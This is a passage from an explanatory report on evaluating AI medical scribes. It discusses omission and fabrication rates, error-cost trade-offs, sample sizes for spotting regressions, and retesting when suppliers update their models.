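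These measures suit software that sorts a fixed set of cases, but not software that writes. Specificity is the share of negative cases that a system correctly leaves unflagged. It can't be calculated for a clinical note, because nobody can count all the false statements the note might have contained but didn't. NHS England requires buyers to obtain a scribe's rate of errors and omissions, which is a better measure for written notes.

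Even a regulator that asks for both omission and fabrication rates has to check that the evaluator can tell the two errors apart. *One note in three* cites a 2025 test by the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) in which an AI judge assessed written conclusions about medical scans. The judge treated omissions as a failure to stick to the evidence, whereas radiologists considered these separate problems.

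### When nobody can put a number on the costs

One objection to the three-task example is that the number of minutes it assigns to each error is made up. Nobody knows whether omitting a heart medicine should count as 1,000 minutes or 10,000, and many people would find the question distasteful.

Most decisions don't need an exact figure for the harm an error does. The pharmacist's search takes 60 minutes and prevents about 2.5 omissions, so it is worthwhile if preventing one omission is worth more than 24 minutes of a pharmacist's time. Nearly everyone would agree that it is, even if they disagreed about exactly how bad the harm is. But if the range of plausible estimates includes the break-even point, the clinic should try to narrow the range before it spends money on better software.

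People who still refuse to trade one harm against another can set a ceiling on one of them instead. A hospital might require that a scribe omit fewer than one allergy in 1,000, then choose the setting with the fewest fabrications among those that meet the requirement. The hospital then doesn't have to decide how many fabrications are as bad as one omission, but it does need a lot of evidence. The scribe would have to record about 3,000 allergies without an omission before the hospital could be 95% confident that the rate was below the ceiling. A strict ceiling can also rule out every available option, including the doctor's own notes.

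### When the model changes

Error profiles also go out of date quickly. After the two cards of early September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and released the next version of Fable on 9 November, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI published further cards on 7 October and 17 November, the second being its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A hospital that took three months to evaluate a model would have finished after its replacement came out.

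But much of the work carries over to the next version. The definition of an item, the test cases, the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error don't depend on the model, so the hospital only has to run the new version and count the errors again. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an omission rate had doubled from 5% to 10%, it would need about 430 relevant facts from each version, or somewhat more if the omissions cluster in a few notes. Detecting smaller changes takes far larger samples, so a routine test will catch a serious decline but not a slight one.

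The tool that counts errors has to stay the same too. If the hospital upgrades its AI judge at the same time as its scribe, it can't tell which upgrade changed the error rate. It should run the new judge on some of the old notes first, and reset any thresholds using its own data. Mistakes in testing can also look like changes in a model. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the tests.

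Catch rates need to be remeasured periodically, even if the reviewers stay the same, because reviewers may check less closely once a better model makes fewer errors.

The objection is strongest when a supplier changes a product without announcing it. OpenAI notes that the scores it gives for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. The scribe census team couldn't get a version number for any of the three products, so it recorded the dates of its notes instead. A hospital without this information doesn't know when to repeat its test, so it has to test on a fixed schedule. If it tests monthly, it could use a worse scribe for up to a month before finding out.
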